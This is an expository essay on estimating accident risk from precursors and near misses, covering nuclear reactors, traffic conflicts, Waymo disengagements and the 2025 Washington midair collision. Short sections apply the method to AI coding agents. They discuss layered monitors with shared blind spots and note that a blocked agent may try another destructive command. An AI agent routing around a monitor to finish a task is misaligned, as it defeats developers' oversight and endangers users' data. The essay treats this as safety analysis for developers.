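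Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is only correct if the barriers fail independently. *An Application of Copulas to Accident Precursor Analysis* (Yi and Bier, 1998) allows for barriers that tend to fail together by using copulas, mathematical functions that describe how strongly several quantities are related. An analyst still has to find out how strong that tendency is.

### The 1982 estimate

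Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. From these they estimated that severe core damage occurred between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, so the new estimate was roughly 34 to 90 times as high. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a core can suffer severe damage without melting.

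A few events accounted for most of the estimate. Three Mile Island, which scored 1 because the damage actually happened, contributed about half, which implies that the scores added up to about 2. In the NRC's current list, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama has a score of 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California has a score of 0.3. On these figures, three of the 169 events made up about 85% of the total.

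Double counting cannot explain most of the gap between the two studies, because dropping every precursor and keeping only the accident would have only halved the estimate. In a preface to the report, William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked whether anyone could say if an accident like Three Mile Island would happen every four years or every 100. A simplified calculation in the same preface suggested that the estimate could be two to three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

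The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, thought the estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, an NRC memo (Minogue, 1983), explains how the institute reached its lower figure. The institute argued that the event trees gave operators too little credit for improvising and that some of the failures were irrelevant. It also assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work. More questionably, it added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, which automatically lowers the rate.

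After the reviews, the NRC's contractors reduced their range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Risk assessments of individual plants averaged about 0.3. Minogue considers these results "not inconsistent" if one leaves out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that the industry has fixed their causes. The figures then roughly agree, since removing 85% of the revised estimate leaves 0.2 to 0.5. But removing the worst events after each round of repairs will always make the history look reassuring. The resulting estimate covers only the faults that remain on the list and omits any that nobody has thought of yet.

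Minogue also warns that the programme's best-known result, the frequency of core damage, was its least reliable. Estimates rely more on extrapolation further along an event tree. Even the failure rate of one important backup, the auxiliary water supply, was estimated from only eight events.

### Was the estimate ever checked?

No American power reactor has suffered severe core damage since 1979. At the rate estimated in 1982, there would have been between eight and 20 such accidents over this period, which covers roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, the true average rate was probably below 0.7 per 1,000 reactor-years. Either the 1982 estimate was too high or the plants became much safer, and the record doesn't show which. The industry's lower estimate implies less than one accident, which is consistent with the record, but a rate 100 times smaller would also be consistent with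 it.

The precursor programme's own estimate fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for the earlier period to 0.16 for 1980 and 1981, according to Sattison. Precursors per year nearly doubled, from about 15 to 29, partly because more reactors were running, but the later precursors were much less serious. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, which covers those two years, could not show that all the decreases in the underlying failure rates were statistically significant. Sattison advises against inferring an overall risk trend from the later reports, because the NRC changed its selection criteria and models so often.

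The ranking of events can also be checked against a later accident. In September 1977 a false signal cut off part of the water supply at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and a relief valve then stuck open. Eighteen months later the accident at Three Mile Island also began with a loss of water supply and a relief valve that stuck open. Yet the Davis-Besse event has a score of only one in 1,000, the lowest that counts as significant, and many events from the 1970s rank above it. At Three Mile Island the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Minogue admits that risk models did not represent this kind of mistake well. Someone using these scores in 1978 to decide what to fix first could easily have put the stuck valve far down the list.

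### Alarm records and oil wells

Core damage is too rare to estimate an event tree's probabilities from it directly. Chemical plants have far more data about the early branches, because their control systems record every time a temperature or pressure leaves its normal range and what brought it back. Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with new data, suit such records. Suppose engineers believe that a backup controller fails one time in ten, and they give this belief the weight of ten observations. If the records then show that it failed two of the 190 times it was needed, the new estimate is (1 + 2)/(10 + 190), or 1.5%.

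Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2012) applied this approach in *Dynamic Risk Analysis Using Alarm Databases to Improve Process Safety and Product Quality*. Their data came from a fluidised catalytic cracking unit, the type of refinery unit involved in the Torrance explosion. The barriers in their trees include automatic controls, operators and emergency shutdown systems. The last barriers rarely have to act, so the analysis uses copulas to estimate how they perform partly from data on the other barriers. The estimates for the last barriers therefore depend heavily on assumptions about how failures of different barriers are related. A plant can check the estimates for the early branches against a few more months of alarms, but it may run for decades without the accident needed to check those at the end of the tree.

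Offshore drilling has intermediate events as well. A kick is an unplanned flow of fluid from the rock into a well, and it can become a leak or a blowout if the crew and equipment fail to control it. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents* (2014), by Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, treats the milder and more severe outcomes as alternative endings of one process, so data on each inform the others. The model is hierarchical, meaning it also uses records from similar operations elsewhere to make up for sparse local data. The researchers found that it outperformed conventional approaches on blowouts. This finding compares statistical methods and gives less assurance about accidents with no precedent in the records.

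### Davis-Besse in 2002

In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant inspected the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and found cracks in three of them. During repairs, one tube came loose. Boric acid in leaking coolant had corroded a cavity through the thick steel around the tube. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's pressure. The leak had probably lasted six to eight years.

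Later that year the plant's owner found two more problems. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the screen on the sump, a pit from which emergency pumps recirculate water after a large leak. Debris in the water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) calculated that the three problems together had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. As of July 2024, no later event had reached the level of a significant precursor.

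Most of this figure comes from one path, a large leak followed by a clogged sump. The analysts replaced the values in their standard model with new ones:

| | Standard model | Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Large leak within a year | 0.000005 | 0.03 |
| Sump fails after a large leak | 0.00005 | 0.2 |
| Staff fail to restore the flow | included above | 0.8 |
| All of these together | 2.5 in 10 billion | 4.8 in 1,000 |

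The tree already contained this path, but estimating the probability of a "large leak" requires knowing how one can happen, and the standard value did not reflect acid eating through the lid. The programme measured the danger well once somebody had found the hole, but a few weeks before the inspection the same calculation would have given a risk about 20 million times too low. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* contrasts the case with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, where earlier damage to the same parts was an obvious warning in hindsight. At Davis-Besse the earlier events were less clearly related to what happened.

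The barriers were also less independent than they appeared. Davis-Besse had two separate emergency cooling systems and a spray system for the containment building, but all of them drew from the same sump. A leak that made cooling necessary could also tear loose the insulation that clogged the sump screen. In some tests of their result, the analysts put the chance of sump failure after a large leak at 0.6, or 12,000 times the standard value, even without the debris and paint problems. The error was therefore not limited to one badly maintained plant.

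Inspectors had already rated the three problems separately. The combined analysis gave a much higher risk than any of these ratings, because a damaged lid makes a leak more likely and a clogged sump makes the same leak more dangerous (NRC, 2004). The combined figure ranged from 2 to 30 in 1,000, depending on the assumptions about the sump.

The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) suggests using precursors to test for such dependence. If two failures occur together more often than their separate rates predict, a model that assumes they are independent is wrong. This check works well when joint failures are fairly common. But Davis-Besse never had a large leak, so its records contained no case in which a leak had clogged the sump.

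### What an AI developer would have to know

A developer could draw a similar tree for an AI coding agent that might destroy a customer's live database. The developer would need the following information for every path to that harm.

| Input | Reactor | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Damage to the core | A precise definition, such as the permanent loss of customer data |
| Initiating events | Rate of grid failures and leaks per reactor-year | Every way in which the agent can begin a destructive action, and its rate per session |
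| Barriers | The pumps and generators that act on each path | The permissions, monitors, human approvals and backups that act on each path |
| Success criterion | Enough water reaches the core | The command never runs, or a backup restores all the data |
| Failure probabilities | How often each barrier fails after the ones before it have failed | The same, for the kinds of action that got past the earlier barriers |
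| Time out of service | How long a pump was broken | How many sessions ran with a monitor switched off or bypassed |

Developers can do some of this for AI agents. A developer controls which credentials an agent receives, can look up whether a monitor was running, and can test whether a backup restores a database. The end state needs no physical threshold, because "the data are gone" is clear enough. The tree would also supply the number missing at the end of the previous section, the share of an agent's mistakes that occur where it has access to a live database.

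The failure probabilities are harder to find, particularly if the developer relies on layers of monitoring. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of destructive commands. If they fail independently, one command in 100 gets past both, but if they have the same blind spots, one in 10 does. Testing the monitors separately would give the same results in either case, so the developer has to run both on the same commands and count how many both miss. The commands must also resemble what the agent would really do. Unlike a broken valve, an agent that a monitor has blocked may try a different command to finish its task.

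It may be impossible to list every initiating event for a general-purpose agent. Reactor analysts began with four and have added to them for decades, even though reactors do one job and change slowly. An agent with access to email, code and payments can begin to cause harm in ways that depend on each user's systems. The National Academy of Engineering warns that it may be impossible to define precursors precisely for new technologies, or where nobody has done a quantitative risk analysis. It recommends that even strict reporting systems allow for serious events that nobody expected. A developer could still calculate scores for a few well-understood paths, such as the deletion of a database, and use them to decide which events to investigate first. The sum of those scores would leave out the harm from every path missing from the trees.

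## Road traffic and self-driving cars: from near-collisions to collisions

Road engineers can estimate a conversion factor without an event tree, because they can measure how close two vehicles came to touching. They study traffic conflicts, situations in which road users would risk colliding if they kept the same speed and direction. Conflicts are far more common than crashes. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports 992 rear-end conflicts in four hours of video at one junction in Surrey, Canada, compared with 14 recorded rear-end crashes in three years.

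Two measures of closeness are common. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction:

**time to collision = distance to collision ÷ closing speed**

A car 20 metres behind a stationary lorry and moving at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Analysts usually keep the lowest value from each encounter. Post-encroachment time is more useful where paths cross. It is the time between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other reaching it.

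Zero is a critical threshold for both measures. When the time to collision is zero, the vehicles touch. When the post-encroachment time is zero, one vehicle reaches the spot where their paths cross just as the other leaves it, and they would collide if it arrived any earlier. Nobody had to choose this threshold or estimate it from past crashes. But it marks contact rather than injury, so engineers need a separate estimate of how severe the crash would be.

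Values above zero have no such fixed meaning. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a time to collision of three seconds could be dangerous on a highway but not for cars slowing towards an urban junction. A post-encroachment time of two seconds is risky for cars but fairly common among cyclists. A count of all conflicts below some value therefore has the same problem as the accident pyramid, because the share that end in a crash varies from place to place.

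### Extrapolating to zero

Analysts use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate to values they have not yet seen. Hydrologists, for example, use it to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the method is attractive for road safety because it estimates the risk from how much conflicts vary in closeness, without crash records or an assumed fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes.

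The most common version is the peaks-over-threshold method. The theory deals with large values, but small times are the dangerous ones, so the analyst first multiplies every time by −1. A conflict at 0.4 seconds becomes −0.4, and a crash is any value of zero or more. The analyst then chooses a cut-off, *u*, and keeps only the conflicts beyond it. (Statisticians call this cut-off the threshold, but it is the analyst's choice, unlike the critical threshold.)

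Next, the analyst fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the remaining conflicts. It has two parameters, a scale σ, which describes how spread out the values are, and a shape ξ, which describes how the tail ends. For a wide class of distributions, the tail comes closer to this form as the cut-off rises, whatever the rest of the data look like. The last step is to read off the probability that a conflict beyond the cut-off reaches zero:

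**probability of a crash = (1 − ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

Suppose cameras film a junction for 100 hours and record 50 conflicts with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, so *u* is −1.5. If the fitted scale is 0.4 and the shape is −0.2, the formula gives a conversion factor of 0.25⁵, or about one collision per 1,000 conflicts. The same curve gives the expected number of conflicts at each level of closeness.

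| Time to collision | Share of the conflicts | Expected number in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 seconds | 100% | 50 |
| Below 1 second | 24% | 12 |
| Below 0.5 seconds | 3% | 1.6 |
| Zero (a crash) | 0.1% | 0.049 |

A year has 8,760 hours, so the junction should have about 4.3 crashes a year if the 100 hours are typical of the year. The analyst can check the middle rows against the video, but not the last row.

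The result depends heavily on the shape parameter. When the shape is negative, the curve has an end point, which is the closest approach that the model allows. If the scale stays at 0.4, small changes in the shape have these effects:

| Shape | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 18 |
| −0.20 | 4.3 |
| −0.25 | 0.07 |
| −0.30 | 0 |

With a shape of −0.30, the curve ends at about 0.17 seconds, so the probability of a crash under the model is zero. Fifty conflicts are far too few to tell these cases apart, because the standard error of the shape would be about 0.11. Reducing that error to 0.025 would take about 1,000 conflicts.

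A cut-off that lets in too much ordinary traffic may keep the Pareto curve from fitting, but one that is too strict leaves few conflicts to study. Analysts often plot the results for many cut-offs and look for a range where the estimated shape stays level, or they keep a fixed share of the data, such as the most extreme 5%, 10% or 12%. Yue and colleagues call both approaches somewhat subjective.

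The method also assumes that the conflicts are independent, but a sensor that logs one encounter many times a second produces a run of similar low values. Partly for this reason, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) used block maxima, the other main version of the theory, which keeps only the most extreme value in each window. The paper applied it to sensor data from self-driving cars in Miami. With block maxima, the analyst has to choose the length of the window instead of a cut-off.

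### How well do the predictions match crash records?

*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) tested the idea on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. The study used a version of block maxima and measured post-encroachment times over eight hours at each site. At seven of 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval based on the site's crash history. A simulation suggested that eight hours was too short to match the precision of four years of crash counts, which would take three to six weeks of observation.

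*Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko's technical report on the same project, shows how badly the simplest models did. They predicted no crashes in four years at 12 of 16 junctions, because their curves ended before reaching zero, and 842 crashes at another. Queues there often stretched back into the junction, so vehicles crossed shortly after one another without much danger, and the measure recorded these crossings as very close calls. Removing some of them improved the fit at that junction, but the models still predicted too few crashes elsewhere. Songchitruksa and Tarko then let the curve vary with traffic conditions.

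The choice of cut-off can matter just as much. Yue and colleagues compared several ways of choosing it at three junctions in Surrey. The existing methods were inspecting plots and using quantile regression, which lets the cut-off vary with traffic. The others estimated the cut-off together with the rest of the model, using different curves for the ordinary conflicts.

| Method | Crashes per year, 72 Ave & 128 St | Crashes per year, 72 Ave & 132 St | Crashes per year, Fraser Hwy & 168 St |
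|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 4.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Inspecting plots | 23.8 | 0.2 | 357.2 |
| Quantile regression | 44.1 | 6.5 | 198.8 |
| Joint model, gamma curve | 13.2 | 2.7 | 130.5 |
| Joint model, lognormal curve | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

Estimates from the same video of the Fraser Highway junction range from about right to more than 100 times too high. The lognormal version was the most accurate and also fitted the conflicts best, so an analyst could have picked it without seeing the crash records. But its 95% interval for that junction runs from 0 to 38 crashes a year. Its cut-offs were also close to the average post-encroachment time, so it treated roughly half of the conflicts as extreme. The theory justifies the Pareto curve only far out in the tail, so the good match may not carry over to other junctions.

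Cameras can only film junctions that already exist, but simulated traffic would let engineers compare designs before building them. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested this by simulating five hours of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, England, and comparing the predicted crash rates with police records for 2021 to 2023. A standard simulator that follows fixed rules gave only zero or invalid predictions. The study also used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When a curve was fitted to each hour simulated with this model and the predictions were averaged, all five junctions' predictions fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded rates. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year, compared with an average recorded rate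 of 1.1.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three crashes in three years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a year, so the intervals were wide. Guessing 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have put all five predictions within their intervals, with an average error of 0.65, although choosing that number requires crash records. The results also depended on how the researchers combined their data. When they fitted one curve to all five hours together, the prediction for one junction fell from 1.79 to 0.01 crashes a year, and only three of the five predictions were within their intervals.

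Liu and colleagues' calculation also seems to contain a mistake. The curve gives the probability that one conflict beyond the cut-off becomes a crash, so the analyst must multiply by the number of such conflicts. The published formula leaves this number out. For the junction with the most crashes, the published parameters imply about six crashes a year for each conflict beyond the cut-off in the five simulated hours. If there were 50 such conflicts, the prediction should have been about 300 a year, but Liu and colleagues report 2.1. Yue and colleagues' formula has a milder form of the problem, since it adds one probability per traffic-light cycle although most cycles contained several conflicts. The close matches in both papers may therefore be partly luck.

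The most direct check of a conversion factor comes from a driving simulator. Cavadas and colleagues analysed 1,287 passing manoeuvres on two-lane roads by 100 drivers. Of these, 463 were near misses, in which the driver finished with less than 1.5 seconds to spare before hitting an oncoming vehicle, and another nine ended in a head-on collision. Collisions therefore made up 1.9% of these 472 manoeuvres, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 3.1%. A curve fitted only to the near misses gives 1.8%. (This takes the scale parameter as 0.383. The paper prints 0.0383, which would make collisions impossible and is probably a misprint.) The two figures are impressively close, but there were only nine collisions, and the drivers knew that they could not get hurt.

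### Drivers who react late

Extrapolation requires the pattern among the observed conflicts to continue to the crash itself, a condition Cavadas and colleagues call sufficiently smooth behaviour. This is plausible if crashes are just conflicts in which the drivers had slightly less time or braked slightly less hard, but less so if crashes usually have a different cause.

Suppose that a junction has 10,000 conflicts a year. In 9,998 of them, the driver sees the danger and brakes, and the time to collision never falls below 0.3 seconds. In the other two, the driver is looking at a phone, does not brake, and crashes. An analyst who films 500 conflicts has about a 90% chance of recording only attentive drivers. The fitted curve would probably end near 0.3 seconds and predict no crashes, although there are two a year. The curve could fit all 500 conflicts perfectly, and the usual tests of fit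 would not reveal the error because they cover only the range where there are data.

A curve fitted mainly to conflicts just under one second can also predict too many crashes. This happens when many drivers wait until the last second and then brake hard, so that such conflicts are common but very few come much closer to a collision.

Analysts can reduce the problem by letting the curve depend on the driver and the road. For example, Cavadas and colleagues found that including the driver's gender improved their model. But roadside cameras rarely show whether a driver was drunk or asleep.

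Liu and colleagues found a related problem in their machine-learning simulator, which produced realistic conflicts but crashes that were useless for prediction. It simulated no crashes at three junctions, and at another its rate was equivalent to 47,304 a year, compared with 2.7 in the police records. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few crashes for the model to learn how people cause them.

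### Why disengagement rates misled

A self-driving car is a deployed AI system with a physical critical threshold, since it crashes, like any other car, when its distance to another object reaches zero. During testing, however, a trained operator often sits behind the wheel and takes over before the car collides with anything. The company records a disengagement each time automated driving ends. The number of disengagements per mile resembles a near-miss rate but is not necessarily one.

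Most disengagements are not near misses. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 2019 tests around Phoenix, Arizona, by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. It estimated that more than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact if the operator had done nothing, so the raw disengagement rate mostly measured routine events. The operator's takeover prevented contact in an estimated 27 cases, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles.

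The disengagement rate also depended on the operators. If a company told them to take over at the slightest doubt, its rate would rise even though its tests became safer. Another company could lower its rate by driving on empty roads. Definitions also differed. Waymo counted every disengagement, while certain California regulations cover only some that are relevant to safety.

### Simulating the crash that the operator prevented

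Waymo instead used counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened after each disengagement if the operator had not taken over. Each simulation started from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data just before the takeover, and ran the software version the car had been using at the time. This showed where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.

A program then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap did not prove that they would have collided, because the other person might have reacted. For example, the car might slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator might see that the pedestrian won't cross and speed up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, so the vehicle behind appears to drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. So when paths overlapped,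 Waymo replaced the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision. If the two still collided, analysts estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The results combine 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
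| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Other | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All contacts | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 | 8 |

(The simulated column includes two real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover.)

Crossing and turning vehicles accounted for five of the eight most severe events once the analysis included the crashes that operators had prevented. From the actual contacts alone, the main danger would have appeared to be other drivers running into the back of the car. Operators can do little about that, but they can often prevent a collision with a vehicle that crosses the car's path. All eight of the most severe events involved a rule violation or other error by another driver, and Waymo did not expect any of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

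The simulation gave each disengagement its own conversion factor, much as the NRC scores each precursor, but the factor was always 0 or 1 because, for simplicity, the model of other road users produced a single response to each situation. If a following driver would have braked in time on seven occasions out of ten, the simulation would record no contact instead of a 30% chance of contact. The model was also proprietary, so outsiders could not easily test it. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive. The simulations also relied on judgements about individual drivers. In one case, a vehicle approached the car at night on the wrong side of the road. Waymo assumed that the driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved, so the simulation ended in a head-on collision at 29 miles per hour.

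### What happened when the operators left

Waymo's cars have since driven far enough without operators to check the early figures. Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. With so few events, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles.

Later data are much more precise. EVwire reported Waymo's figures for the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction compared with human drivers, over more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Those figures imply the following rates.

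| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.013 | 0.22 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Any injury | 0.7 | 3.9 |

Waymo's safety page gives a serious-injury rate of 0.01, which agrees with the first row. The company's previous update, at 170 million miles, showed nearly the same reductions. Waymo calculates the comparison itself, and the result depends on choosing human drivers on similar roads. The same comparison is hard to make for its competitors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that American companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive.

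The 2020 data give eight airbag-level crashes in 6.1 million miles, or 1.3 per million. This is about four times the cars' later rate and slightly below the later human benchmark of 1.7. With eight events, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes the human rate. The early data therefore could not show that the cars were safer than human drivers, or by how much.

The early data were even less informative about serious injuries. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 6.1 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.3 over the same distance, so there was roughly a one in four chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars were no safer. By the rule of three, the upper limit on Waymo's rate was about 0.5 per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark.

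The three actual airbag-level crashes alone give a rate of 0.5 per million miles, which is closer to the later figure than the estimate that includes simulations is. The simulations may still have been accurate for the 2019 software. Waymo used them to find and fix weaknesses in its software and tested new versions against the same scenarios, so a correct forecast for the 2019 software would be too high for its successors. The cars also moved into new cities with different traffic. Nobody let the 2019 software drive 100 million miles without an operator, so the original estimate has never been fairly tested.

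The early data were probably more useful for deciding what to fix. In those data, crossing and turning vehicles were the main source of severe crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a later study of 56 million driverless miles, in which Waymo had 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers, a larger reduction than for crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo may have achieved this by fixing the problems it found, or the simulations may have exaggerated those problems.

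### When there is no zero

Suppose the developer of a coding agent wants to use the peaks-over-threshold method. A monitor gives each of the agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. The developer can choose a cut-off of 80 and fit a Pareto curve to the scores above it. The curve might accurately predict how many actions will score above 99 next month.

The method fails at the last step, where a road engineer calculates the probability of reaching zero, because a score of 100 doesn't mean that a database has been damaged. An agent might delete a database with a routine-looking command that scored 40, and an action that scored 99 might be harmless. To learn how scores relate to damage, the developer would need records of many real failures, which the method is meant to do without. Researchers who apply the same statistics to language models also have to find a quantity whose value at failure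 they know.

Some agents do have such a quantity. If an agent spends from an account that must not be overdrawn, the remaining balance has a critical threshold at zero, and the developer can study how close the agent comes to it. Even then, the smoothness assumption could fail, because an agent that usually makes small purchases might empty the account with a single payment.

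## Washington's airport: thousands of close passes before the 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA), killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Radar, which measures the distance between aircraft, had already recorded thousands of close passes between helicopters and airliners there. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, did not routinely count them.

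The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the route. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeters had probably shown an altitude about 100 feet too low, and its instructor pilot had probably mistaken another aircraft for the jet.

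### The counts

Michigan Public (2025) reported the first counts in March 2025, when the NTSB released its preliminary findings. These counts cover 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings from October 2021 to December 2024. The middle row below comes from the final report.

| Horizontal and vertical separation both below | Close passes | Per 100,000 operations | One per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) and 400 feet | 15,214 | 1,611 | 62 operations |
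| 600 feet and 400 feet | 210 | 22 | 4,500 operations |
| 1,500 feet and 200 feet | 85 | 9 | 11,100 operations |

(The final report gives the last rate as 0.004% of operations, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.)

These rates include many flights that never encountered a helicopter. All 85 of the closest passes involved arriving airliners, so the rate per landing was about twice as high. Only about 7% of landings used Runway 33 when traffic was arriving from the south. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, just 523 helicopter flights used the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened.

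Airline pilots filed about 18 voluntary reports a year of close calls with helicopters near DCA, while radar recorded about 4,700 passes a year under the widest criterion. The NTSB points out that some pilots may not have noticed the other aircraft, and others may have had it safely in sight and seen no reason to file a report.

### What the data would have supported before the accident

At the end of 2024, an analyst with all these records could have said that helicopters and airliners came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 13 times a day, and could have made a short list of places to examine. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 show 348 encounters within 500 feet involving helicopters on Routes 1 and 4. Several pilots had reported close calls near runway 33, and about half of the helicopters on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude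 limit at least once.

Route 4 would have been on the list, but not necessarily at the top. On one stretch of the helicopter routes, 44% of recorded positions were above the altitude limit, compared with 17% on the northern part of Route 4. Alerts from airliners' collision-avoidance systems pointed to areas around bridges farther up and down the river. The best reason to put Route 4 first was the 75-foot gap, which an analyst could have calculated without counting any close passes.

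Nobody could have estimated the probability of a collision from these counts, let alone predicted its date. With no collisions in 85 narrow passes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.5% on the chance that such a pass ends in a collision. At 26 such passes a year, that allows up to 0.9 collisions a year. But someone who had never counted a close pass would get the same limit from 39 months without a collision, because the number of passes cancels out. At the other extreme, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) puts the rate for jet transports at about one midair collision per 650 million flight hours. If the flights at DCA lasted two hours each and were no more dangerous than average, that rate would mean one collision about every 1,100 years.

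Extrapolating from the distances, as road engineers do, would not have given a consistent estimate of the collision rate. Suppose that aircraft pass each other at random and collide if they come within 75 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. The number of passes within given limits should then be proportional to the horizontal limit multiplied by the vertical limit. The 15,214 passes would imply about three collisions a year, the 210 would imply one every two and a half years, and the 85 would imply one every eight years.

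The forecasts disagree because pilots and controllers were keeping most aircraft apart. To extrapolate further, the analyst would need to know how often they would fail to keep aircraft apart in the last few hundred feet. In many of the close passes, the helicopter crew probably had the airliner in sight. A crew watching the wrong aircraft may not react to the airliner, and a curve fitted to the ordinary passes could easily fail to account for such cases.

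### One collision and the other airports

The accident does not establish the conversion factor either. One collision and 85 narrow passes give an estimate of about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 6.3%. Even this interval is misleading, because investigators counted the passes at DCA only after a collision had happened there. If 20 airports each had 85 narrow passes and only one had a collision, the conversion factor across all of them would be about one in 1,700. An analyst who studied only the airport with the collision would estimate one in 85, which is 20 times too high.

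A fair test would be to count close passes the same way at many airports, including those with no collision, and then check whether later collisions happened mostly where rates were high. Midair collisions are so rare that the test could take decades, but comparing the rates would still show whether DCA's was unusual.

The NTSB's final report contains one such comparison. It uses resolution advisories, the alerts in which an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend. From February 2020 to February 2025, DCA had 13.9 of these per 10,000 nearby flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. It ranked 114th of the 257 airports tracked, so a regulator who started with the highest rates would have examined more than 100 other airports first.

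However, this comparison is a poor test of the close-pass data. It includes alerts caused by any kind of aircraft, and the system does not give these instructions below about 900 feet, so it could not have given one at the altitude where the collision happened. The Torrance refinery's carbon monoxide alarms had the same weakness.

A better comparison of airports should be possible. In April 2025 the FAA published an analysis of airports with charted helicopter routes, using radar data as well as alerts and reports, but it left DCA for a separate review. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) shows how such a comparison could work for runway incursions, a different hazard in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it should not be. It ranks American airports that have FAA control towers by incursions per operation and estimates how uncertain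 each rank is. It adjusts extreme rates towards the average when an airport has little data, so that one bad year does not put a quiet airport at the top of the list.

### Who had the data

No organisation both saw the whole pattern and acted on it.

| Organisation | What it had | What it made of the data |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic branch | Radar data, alerts, and reports from pilots and controllers | Did not identify the risk of a collision between helicopters and airliners at DCA |
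| FAA's data-sharing programme | Pooled data from more than 250 participants | Found some risk near the bridges |
| PSA Airlines, which operated the jet | Its own pilots' reports and pooled alert data that arrived three to six months late | Found no heightened risk of collision with helicopters |
| US Army | No near-miss reports from the area and no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data | Did not know how often its helicopters flew too high |
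| Controllers in DCA's tower | Daily experience and reports of close calls | Asked the FAA to move or remove Route 4 |

The controllers had formed a working group after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, in the same area as the 2025 collision. When the FAA did not move the route, they asked it to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used "hotspot" for hazards on the ground.

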